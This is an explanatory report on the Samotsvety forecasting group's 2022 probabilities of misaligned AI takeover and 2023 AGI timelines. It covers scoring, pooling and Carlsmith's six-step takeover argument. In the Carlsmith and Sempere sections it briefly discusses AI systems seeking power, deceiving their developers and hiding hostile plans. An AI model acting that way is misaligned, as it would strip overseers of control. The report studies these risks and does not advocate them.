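# Samotsvety's Forecasts of AI Risk (2022) and AGI Timelines (2023)

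## The forecasting group, its record and the terms of its forecasts

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who put probabilities on questions about geopolitics, technology and risks to humanity. In September 2022 the group published pooled forecasts about artificial intelligence, including a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. In January 2023 it published new probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks. The main reason to take the group's forecasts seriously is its record on other questions. Definitions differ from one question to the next, which affects what each probability means.

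### Members

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group by forecasting as a team on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up. The site later became INFER. According to Samotsvety, the founders then invited people with very strong accuracy records and sensible comments. Most came from Good Judgment Open, and a few from INFER or Metaculus; Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are also public forecasting sites. Some strong forecasters joined through social ties, which tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes AI risk unusually seriously. Six of the eleven 2022 forecasters had been highly engaged in the movement before they joined.

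About five members had some expertise in AI, mostly at a junior level. Lifland had researched adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs built to fool them) as a final-year undergraduate and had then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Alex Lyzhov was a doctoral student in machine learning. The others included a finance professional, an epidemiology student, a philosopher and an MBA candidate. The members' one common text on AI risk was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most had read it, those short of time had skimmed it or watched the talk, and the group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings.

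### The track record

Forecasting sites mostly grade people by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the score for a forecast $p$ as $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Cultivate Labs, whose software runs both INFER and Good Judgment Open, adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast gets 0.5.

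The three founders twice won the team competition on CSET-Foretell and INFER. Samotsvety reports a relative score of -0.912 for 2020, against -0.062 for the next team. In 2021 the team scored -3.259, the runner-up -0.889 and INFER's own "Pro Forecasters" -0.267. The team did place first, but the large margins are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem.

The reason lies in how Cultivate Labs builds the score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula for one question:

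$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\,(B_t - M_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of days the question stayed open, $B_t$ is the forecaster's Brier score on day $t$, and $M_t$ is the median score among everyone with a live forecast that day. The sum includes only days when the forecaster had a forecast in place. A negative result means the forecaster beat the typical participant. The leaderboard adds these results across all questions rather than averaging them.

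A total of this kind grows with every question a good forecaster answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which Sempere wrote with Alex Lawsen, puts good forecasters at about -0.05 or better per question. If team totals accumulate as individual ones do, a team with exactly that edge reaches -3.25 after 65 questions and -0.90 after 18. That difference is almost as large as the whole 2021 gap, even though skill per question is the same. Forecasters can also improve their totals by copying the mean forecast. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%, and the event does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while someone who copies the mean forecast of 40% scores 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the mean forecast never does worse than the average score of the others and usually does better, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about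 a question can usually gain by answering it this way.

The rule also does not always reward honest forecasts. When a question resolves early, the days before it resolved count as full participation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster who believes the 10% and will drop to zero after two weeks gets the best expected score by initially forecasting about 74%. This incentive was known on the site. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes Yagudin's comment on a question about antitrust suits against big technology companies, where he noted that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would come years later, when the score would probably no longer matter to him. Nothing suggests that exploiting the rule explains the team's wins, but the incentive is a reason not to treat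 the leaderboard as a pure measure of honest probabilities.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its front page, described the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team" on relative Brier score. But by the totals on the group's record page, the team's score was almost 15 times the runner-up's in 2020 and 3.7 times in 2021. Because this ratio varies so much between seasons, it is a poor guide to how much better one team forecasts than another.

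The members' scores on Good Judgment Open are better evidence, because they are averages and volume alone cannot inflate them. The record page lists scores for twelve members, each beside a median, and all twelve beat it. Yagudin has 0.185 against 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29 and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301. Each member's error is between 63% and 82% of the median. This ratio matters more than the raw score because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns, Brier scores are not comparable between sets of questions with different base rates. Anyone can score well on events that almost never happen. Vidur Kapur's 0.276 looks much worse than Jonathan Mann's 0.156, but the medians beside them are 0.372 and 0.246, so Kapur was probably answering harder questions.

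There are two reasons to give the group's record less weight. The group chose many of its members for their forecasting scores, which reflect some luck as well as skill. Samotsvety (2023) also notes that the record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months, and accuracy on those may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

### How the 2022 questions arose

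The AI forecasts grew out of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on the moral importance of the long-run future. The review argued that MacAskill put the risk of AI takeover too low, and it mentioned the group's discussions of the Carlsmith report. Lifland had expected a great deal of scepticism, but almost every member gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070. Peter Wildeford, a fellow forecaster, asked in the comments whether the group would share its numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had separately asked for forecasts on three questions. Lifland surveyed the members on five questions, including those three, and published the results.

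Two of the five, the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and the probability of transformative AI by 2100, came from the review. The foundation's three were the probability of AGI within 20 years, of AGI by 2100, and of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. About two weeks after the post, the foundation's Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on nearly the same three propositions. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, added a note that the fund would very probably never pay them.

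### The Carlsmith report and the vocabulary of risk

The Carlsmith report concerns a particular kind of system, which it calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans on the basis of a model of the world. And its model represents with reasonable accuracy what it would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people. This report writes APS-AI for short. Carlsmith then breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

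1. Building APS-AI becomes possible and financially feasible.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. It is much harder to build APS-AI that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build APS-AI that would, but that still looks attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
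6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the six multiply to give the total. People who disagree about the total can use this format to find which steps they disagree on. Carlsmith acknowledges that the steps are imprecise, the probabilities are subjective, and a long chain of steps can mislead. The argument also covers only scenarios in which AI systems themselves seek power, not other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

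Misaligned AI takeover, the subject of the first 2022 question, corresponds to the fifth step, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a surviving humanity that had lost all control over its future could also qualify. Carlsmith separates the fifth and sixth steps because someone might think that a world run by AI systems could still turn out well.

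Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. TAI is defined by its consequences, whereas APS-AI is defined by its abilities, and a system could in principle be one without being the other.

The 2022 questions differ in two other ways that matter when combining their answers. Unlike the foundation's three questions, the takeover and TAI questions exclude worlds in which some other catastrophe comes first. The foundation's question about catastrophe also counts any existential catastrophe that AI causes, while the takeover question counts only misaligned takeovers. Lifland wrote that this wider scope made a "non-negligible" difference to his answer, and guessed that it did for several others.

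### Two definitions of AGI

Samotsvety forecast the arrival of "AGI" twice, in September 2022 and January 2023, and did not mean the same thing by it.

| | 2022 definition | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | FTX Foundation | Samotsvety, building on a Metaculus question |
| Condition | AI transforms the world as deeply as would happen if programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less | A system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts |
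| What counts | Effect on the world | Performance under questioning |
| Room for judgement | AI need not replace every job; AI that causes human extinction counts automatically | Forecasters read the definition "in spirit" |

In an adversarial Turing test, judges question a machine and several people and try in good faith to identify the machine, while the people try to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. "Top-5%" refers to a person who answers general and specialised knowledge questions better than 95% of the population.

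A system could pass this test and still fall short of the 2022 definition. It might cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, or law and habit might keep it out of most workplaces, and the economy would then change only slowly. The opposite case is at least as likely. A fleet of AI researchers and engineers could transform the economy even though any attentive judge could identify each of them within minutes, because it answered too fast or knew too much. Samotsvety acknowledged this second problem, conceding that interrogators might still detect an AI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high, and so it said to read the definition in spirit. That instruction removes some edge cases, but it also leaves each forecaster to decide what the spirit is, and two members who both wrote "2035" may have had different events in mind.

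### Pooling the answers

The group combined individual forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Each probability $p_i$ is converted to odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$. The pooled odds $\bar{o}$ are the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ individual odds, and the pooled probability is $\bar{o}/(1+\bar{o})$.

The lowest and highest answers to the takeover question in 2022 were 3% and 91.5%. The plain average of these two is 47%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of their odds gives a lower figure. The odds are about 0.031 and 10.8, their product is 0.333, and its square root is 0.577, which converts to a probability of 0.577/1.577, or about 37%. The pooled figure is lower because 3% is further from even odds (32 to 1 against) than 91.5% is (11 to 1 in favour).

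An advantage of pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds is that if everyone learns the same new fact and agrees that it doubles the odds, the pooled odds double too. The group therefore gets the same result whether it pools before or after learning the fact. Plain averages of probabilities lack this property. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for plain averages, using the case of two experts who say 1% and 10% and a listener who has no idea which of them to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, but a listener who thinks that one of the two is right, and gives each an even chance of being the one, should say 5.5%, which is the plain average. The choice of method depends on whether forecasters disagree because they have different pieces of evidence, which should be combined, or because they hold rival views, one of which is correct. For AI risk, the second description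 seems at least as apt.

In 2022 Samotsvety also dropped the lowest forecast (3%) and the highest (91.5%) before pooling the remaining nine. This keeps one member's extreme forecast from skewing the result, but it hides how far apart the members were. In 2023 the group published both the plain mean and the pooled odds, which differed by at most about one percentage point for the probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

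## The 2022 forecasts of AI takeover and catastrophe

Eleven members answered Lifland's survey in September 2022. For each of the five questions, Samotsvety published the pooled answer, a pooled answer from the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining, and the lowest and highest individual answers.

| Question | All eleven | The five not highly engaged | Lowest and highest | Assumes no earlier catastrophe? |
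|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% | Yes, none before APS-AI |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% | Yes, none before TAI |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% | No |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% | No |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% | No |

The 25% assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, so a reader who gives such a catastrophe a 10% chance would lower it to about 22.5%. The members may have had a similar allowance in mind, since their 73% for AGI by 2100 is about nine-tenths of their 81% for TAI. But the two terms have different definitions, so catastrophes may not explain the whole gap.

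The 38% forecast for catastrophe is conditional on AGI having already arrived, which is partly why it is so much higher than the 25% forecast for takeover. Dividing 25% by the 81% chance of TAI gives roughly 31% for takeover if TAI arrives. The remaining gap between 31% and 38% is consistent with the catastrophe question's wider scope and its earlier date for AGI, which would leave people less time to prepare.

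### Trimming and the spread of answers

Lifland did not publish the individual forecasts, but his ranges give the highest and lowest answers to each question, which he dropped before pooling. The pooled takeover forecast of 25% means that the natural logarithms of the other nine members' odds average about -1.10. Adding back the dropped answers, with log odds of -3.48 (for 3%) and +2.38 (for 91.5%), brings the average to -1.00, or 27%. The same calculation raises the catastrophe forecast from 38% to about 42% and the TAI forecast from 81% to 84%, and it moves both AGI forecasts by less than two points. Trimming made little difference because the extreme answers lay on both sides of the pooled figures and partly cancelled out.

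When a reader asked why the ranges were so wide, Lifland replied that wide ranges are common on questions this hard and often come from deep differences in intuition that discussion does not resolve. He would have been more worried by a narrow range, as a sign that members were copying one another. He added that on a few questions there were one or two outliers at each end and the other estimates were fairly close together. Another commenter pointed out that even one person's estimate can change a lot. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and whichever considerations were on his mind.

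One reader suggested a histogram, which would have helped people decide how much to rely on the pooled estimate. A pooled 25% could come from nine people who all say about 25%, or from a cluster near 10% and another near 50%.

### The five members from outside effective altruism

Lifland calculated the separate figures to reduce the worry that the group was repeating the beliefs of its social circle. The five were slightly more confident than the whole group that TAI and AGI would arrive by 2100, and less confident that AGI would arrive within 20 years. They differed far more on the dangers, with pooled odds of takeover and of catastrophe that were each about half the full group's.

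Comparing 14% with 25% understates the disagreement, because the 25% includes the five forecasters' own estimates. If 14% fairly represents the five, the other six must have a pooled estimate of about 42% for the untrimmed group's figure to be 27%. For catastrophe, the corresponding figures are 23% for the five and about 60% for the six. These are rough reconstructions, but they suggest that the headline figures average two groups with rather different views.

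The subgroup's figures are also sensitive to individual forecasts. If Lifland trimmed the subgroup's forecasts in the same way, as his description of the method implies, each figure combines the forecasts of three people. If all three forecasts were 14%, changing one to 40% would raise the combined figure to about 21%.

The split also doesn't show which side to trust. The six may have worried more because they had studied the subject for longer, or they may have been drawn to effective altruism partly because they already found AI alarming. The five were not complete outsiders, since one shared the movement's aims without taking part in it and several became more involved after joining Samotsvety.

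### Lifland's six probabilities

The post did not include the forecasters' reasoning because they did not have time to write it up. Two of the group's founders published their reasoning elsewhere, one with an estimate above the pooled 25% and the other with one below it.

Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, took Carlsmith's six steps, moved the deadline from 2070 to 2100 and put a probability on each:

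$$0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \approx 0.35$$

He originally published 40%, then found he had multiplied the numbers wrongly. Like the group's takeover forecast, the estimate is conditional on no other catastrophe happening first.

**Feasibility (80%).** Lifland used his probability for TAI, since he did not think the figure for APS-AI would differ much. He took a soft lower bound from the "bio anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computation needed for TAI by comparison with biology. The report gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100 even if developers had to match the computation of all animals in history. Lifland went higher because AI was already speeding up AI research a little, for instance by helping Google's programmers and improving Nvidia's chip designs. He also thought that training models with human feedback on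 many kinds of tasks was a somewhat plausible route to TAI. He gave TAI only a 10–15% chance within ten years, but eighty years seemed to him a very long time to refine the methods and add computing power.

**Incentives (85%).** He expected systems that plan and understand their strategic position to be much more useful than those that do not. More general systems, closer to APS-AI, had so far tended to work better, and he saw only reasons for that advantage to grow.

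**Alignment difficulty (75%).** He thought controlling an agent much more capable than oneself would be very hard, like being a child who must hire an adult to run a company. He saw little hope in the existing technical strategies. His main hope was that weaker AI systems could automate some of the research into aligning stronger ones, though he did not know how far that would go.

**High-impact failures (90%).** He argued that if developers deploy one misaligned system, they will probably deploy many, because whatever makes alignment hard for one developer makes it hard for the others. Even if people start out careful, the systems will become more capable and more numerous.

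**Disempowerment (80%).** Lifland thought that only a narrow range of AI abilities would be enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not enough to disempower humanity. He kept some hope that a "warning shot", a huge but survivable failure, would alert people to the danger, or that killing everyone would turn out to be extremely hard.

He put the probability of catastrophe at 95% if AI systems took power, because he expected most of the goals they might then pursue to produce a future with almost nothing that humans value.

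The feasibility estimate draws on a quantitative model and several other forecasts. The later estimates rest mostly on analogy and intuition, supported by reviews of the Carlsmith report that Lifland found persuasive. The two reviews he liked best, by Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, were among the most pessimistic. Soares put the risk by 2070 above 77%, and Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Lifland said that his own estimate could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after further thought. He had raised it somewhat after hearing the other members discuss AI risk, so his 35% is not fully independent of theirs.

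Within a week of the group's post, Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, gave a higher figure, about 50%, for an existential catastrophe from AI. This covered every kind of AI catastrophe and had no deadline. He split it by when AGI arrives:

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
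| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 50.45%. The risk falls by only 20 percentage points between the earliest and latest arrival dates, so Lifland thought delay would help only modestly. This follows from how he divided the half of futures that go well. In 10% of all futures, alignment turns out fairly easy, and timing hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve it mainly through technical work, and extra years help most in these futures. In the last 20%, governments and companies also coordinate to slow development. Lifland was unsure whether delay would help with that, because the developers in the lead by then might care less about safety.

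### Where Lifland and Carlsmith disagree

Carlsmith had reached about 5% with the same six steps in April 2021.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
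| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Product | about 5% | about 35% | 6.8 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the gap between Lifland's estimate and Carlsmith's. Putting Lifland's numbers for just those two steps into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total from 5% to 19%. Using only Lifland's number for feasibility raises it to about 6%.

The later deadline matters much less. Carlsmith notes that later dates would raise his numbers, but Lifland had also estimated the risk by 2070, at 30%. For that estimate, he used the same 65% for feasibility as Carlsmith, put incentives at 90% and left the other four probabilities as they are in the table.

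Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will meet, and he was much less sure how hard that is. He thought training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system must also look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system actively deceived its developers, and he expected liability, regulation and fear of personal harm to make companies wary. Lifland was more inclined to accept Soares's reply that people under commercial pressure will persuade themselves that things look fine, so the system may not need to look very good.

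Carlsmith and Lifland disagree about disempowerment partly because they disagree about how much trouble humanity could survive. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the loss of all human control. He thought the world might still respond effectively after a failure on that scale, especially if AI abilities grew slowly. Lifland thought that a system able to do that much damage could probably do far worse. Their main disagreement is over how long AI systems would be able to cause a disaster but unable to take control. A long period would give people warnings while they could still act on them, but if the period is short, humanity may lose control in the first very costly failure.

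By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate above 10%, so when Lifland wrote, their estimates were closer than they appear in the table. Carlsmith's high and low inputs had also given totals from about 1% to 40%, a range that includes Lifland's answer. The inputs can easily differ this much because nobody has data that would settle whether the probability for alignment difficulty should be 40% or 75%.

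Carlsmith and Lifland also thought that splitting the risk into six steps could make the total too low. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, and each additional step lowers the product. They may also estimate later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith added that catastrophe could occur without all six steps holding, and would have added a percentage point or two to his 5% for such cases. Lifland criticized the framing, arguing that humanity is safe only if it reaches a state in which no developer anywhere releases a dangerous system, and that a forecaster who pictures one system going wrong can easily forget how many others there are.

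### Sempere's reasons for doubt

Sempere wrote in 2023 that these calculations might tend to produce low totals because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several separate things to go wrong. He thought a careful forecaster should give some weight to each possibility, but felt pressure in his circle simply to accept Soares's argument that the method is biased. He estimated a chance of about 40% that APS-AI would become feasible by 2070 and about 10% for "doom". He was mainly criticizing people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a lifetime at 70% or 80% or more, and had recently met someone who gave 96% by 2070.

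Much of Sempere's unease was about long arguments built from imprecise concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed were based on an idea of AI as an idealised reasoner pursuing a fixed goal, or as a much more powerful version of Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that improved its own rules of thumb. Modern AI systems work quite differently, by learning from data. Some of the old fears, such as that AI would seek world domination or be good at hiding hostile plans until the right moment, might not apply to them by default, and Sempere did not know which still did. He agreed that an arbitrarily capable AI system would be dangerous, but denied that much follows from this about systems in the next few decades, since the dangers might first appear in milder forms.

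His example of a neat argument failing in this way was the proposal to fund government entirely from a tax on land values. In theory the tax distorts no decisions, because nobody can make more land, but someone must measure what the land would be worth without its buildings, and that can introduce inefficiency.

He also argued that selection effects shape which arguments people hear, because a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous and no comparable community has spent years building the case against. Sempere quoted a casual discussion among Samotsvety members on this point. According to one passage, Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists all sincerely feel that they have answered every common objection. Someone who hears about AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will usually go and do something else, so the best sceptical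 case may never get written. The discussion also included the caveat that one-sided effort does not make a view false, since defenders of evolution were right even though they once compiled long lists of replies to creationists.

Sempere noted that other members had made counterpoints but did not set them out, though some counterpoints appeared in the comments. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, replied that people had argued about the subject for decades, so a reader could now examine the main arguments directly. The commenter argued that unequal effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth, and that machine learning researchers, who far outnumber AI safety researchers, also had good reason to publish any strong rebuttal they found. Sempere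 answered that MIRI paid people to make its case, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say it was wrong.

Selection of this kind mainly weakens conclusions reached by comparing the arguments on each side and finding the worried side's better. It does much less to weaken evidence from experiments or from observing AI systems at work, which Sempere said would still move him. The argument applies to the 2022 forecasts because the forecasters had together worked through one long case for concern, the Carlsmith report. Critical reviews of the report existed, and one reviewer put the total risk at 0.00002%, but a review is not equivalent to an opposing case developed over years. Carlsmith partly shared this worry about selection, noting that he and the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

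Sempere's last argument was that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often came to think the risk was higher. He took this as a warning sign, because separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. He had seen something similar at a rationality camp for teenagers he helped with. He admitted that this reason was personal and might not carry over to others, and that he was partly arguing against a worldview from 2016–2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

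For the group's future forecasts he suggested adding a question about whether the model itself is sound. If a model gives a risk $m$, its concepts hold up with probability $r$, and the risk is $u$ if they do not, then the overall risk is:

$$P = r\,m + (1-r)\,u$$

A forecaster who starts with Lifland's 35%, gives his concepts an even chance of holding up, and puts the risk at 5% if they do not would arrive at 20%. The formula can also raise the estimate, since someone who thinks the model omits other dangers could choose a $u$ higher than $m$.

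Sempere's numbers were less reassuring than the tone of his essay. If his 10% chance of doom has the same 2070 deadline as his 40% chance that APS-AI is feasible, he gave doom about a 25% chance once APS-AI is feasible. Carlsmith's original figures imply about 8%, and Lifland's figures for 2070 imply about 46%. A little under half of the gap between Sempere's and Lifland's overall forecasts came from Sempere's doubt that APS-AI would be feasible by 2070.

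## The 2023 forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Samotsvety made its 2023 forecasts after Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, asked for up-to-date figures for its review of published estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss their predictions. Three days later, Misha Yagudin, Jonathan Mann and Nuño Sempere published forecasts from eight unnamed members. Each member gave the probability that AGI would arrive by each of three dates, and the years by which that probability would reach three given levels. AGI here meant a system that could pass the adversarial Turing test.

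| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
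| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The members' average year for a 50% chance of AGI is 2041, which is later than most of their individual answers. Six of the eight chose a year between 2034 and 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. The median is 2038.

Some of the individual forecasts look like rough estimates. F1 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 39% chance by 2030, a rise of 29 percentage points in two years, but added only 11 points over the next four. F1 may have had a specific reason to expect a breakthrough around 2029, but people who answer six related questions separately often produce uneven forecasts like this.

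Pooling the eight forecasts for 2030 by the geometric mean of their odds gives:

$$\bar{o} = (0.639 \times 0.389 \times 0.351 \times 0.538 \times 0.667 \times 0.493 \times 0.250 \times 0.299)^{1/8} \approx 0.429$$

These odds convert to 0.429/1.429, or 30%. The plain mean is 30.5%, so the pooling rule hardly matters here.

### What the intervals measure

Samotsvety also published 50%, 80% and 95% "confidence intervals" for each average. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers. For AGI by 2030, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points and the interval runs from 16% to 45%. If members' answers follow a bell curve, about 95% of similar forecasters would give an answer in that range.

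The intervals therefore describe how much the members disagreed. A confidence interval for the mean would be narrower, about 25% to 36%, because averaging eight answers cancels some of the variation. Adamczewski (2024) worried in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that casual readers of a large survey of AI researchers might confuse these two kinds of interval.

The intervals show uncertainty about the year by which AGI reaches a given probability, not the range of years in which it might arrive. The 95% interval for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059, but members on average gave AGI only a 63% chance by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Those forecasts imply roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives after 2059 or never.

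The 95% interval for the year in which the probability of AGI reaches 90% runs from 2008 to 2320. It starts 15 years before the forecast because the formula extends equally far in both directions, while the answers have a long tail only toward later years. A commenter, EdoArad, suggested treating errors as ratios, so that a forecaster is as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low. Applying the same 1.96 standard deviations to the logarithm of the number of years after 2023 gives an interval from about 2057 to 2448 and moves the central estimate from 2164 to 2143. Samotsvety's own geometric mean of these answers is 2163, almost the same as the plain mean, because it uses calendar years rather than the number of years after 2023.

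The 2164 average also leaves out F1 and F6, who both gave AGI an 80% to 90% chance of ever arriving. F1 thought an unrecoverable catastrophe might prevent it. F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI, and said advanced AI could increase those risks, for example if used in nuclear command and control. They also gave the highest probabilities for 2030 and the earliest years for a 50% chance. Both expected AGI soon if it came at all, but were not certain that civilisation would last long enough to build it. The median of the six dated answers is 2160. If the two "never" answers count as later than any date, the median of all eight is 2225.

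Samotsvety wrote that its forecast for 2030 also depended significantly on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without a blockade or invasion, AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely", though the group called this highly uncertain. If that means a proportional increase, the average forecast rises from 30.5% to about 37%. These two figures imply that the group saw at least a one-in-six chance of a blockade or invasion, even if either would make AGI by 2030 impossible. If either would only cut the average forecast in half, the implied chance is about 29%.

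### How far the forecast moved

In September 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years (by late 2042). Four months later it gave almost the same probability of AGI by 2030. A straight line between the 2023 averages for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for late 2042, so the odds of AGI by then had roughly doubled. The probability of AGI by 2100 rose less, from 73% to 81%.

Samotsvety described the 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is a fair description of the figures for 2100, but Epoch AI's description of the new timelines as "significantly shorter" is better for the next two decades.

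The change in pooling method does not explain the shift, because dropping the highest and lowest 2023 forecasts for 2030, as Lifland had done in 2022, leaves the pooled figure at 30%. A change in who answered could explain part of it. Samotsvety said the two sets of forecasters were very similar, but there were eleven in 2022 and eight in 2023. At least one member in 2022 gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2042, whereas the lowest 2023 forecasts imply about 36% by then. That member either raised their forecast sharply or did not answer again. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the forecasts are anonymous. Samotsvety also warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part.

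One of the group's three reasons for its new numbers was that members had had more time to think, including about how much to worry that they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. This does little to explain why the forecasts rose, since worrying about one-sided arguments for AI progress would normally make a forecaster less confident in that progress.

Members had also moved away from methods that ignore the details of AI research and only ask how long people have been trying. The simplest such method is Laplace's rule of succession. After $n$ years without success, it gives the chance of success within the next $m$ years as:

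$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If AI research began in 1956, there had been 67 unsuccessful years by the end of 2022. Laplace's rule then gives AGI about an 11% chance by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 53% by 2100. But the rule starts by giving the first year a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for a problem this hard. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" method starts from a more plausible chance and also considers other ways to count attempts, such as by the number of researchers. Epoch AI lists the method's results as 6%, 11% and 20% for the same three dates.

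Some members still gave substantial weight to these methods in 2023, but the group relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Changing the weights can move a forecast substantially without any new belief about AI. Giving equal weight to Davidson's 11% for 2050 and a direct estimate of 80% produces a forecast of about 46%. Reducing the weight on Davidson's figure to a quarter raises it to 63%. Epoch AI considered the shift away from these methods a large factor in the shorter timelines. The shift also left the forecasts more exposed to the selection effects that troubled Sempere.

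The last reason was new evidence. Members had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems, had seen other people build new applications with them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing another investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two forecasts.

A commenter asked whether members were also making one-year forecasts about AI, which would help people decide how much to trust the longer-term ones. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some loose expectations for the next generation of language models and had encouraged others to do the same, but did not plan to publish his on the forum.

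### The dispute over the Turing test

The two forecasts also used different definitions of AGI, and a change of definition can move a forecast by more than the shift between 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers as an example. The median year for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. As Adamczewski points out, these questions should have nearly the same answer, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Samotsvety's two questions differed in wording at least as much as the survey's did.

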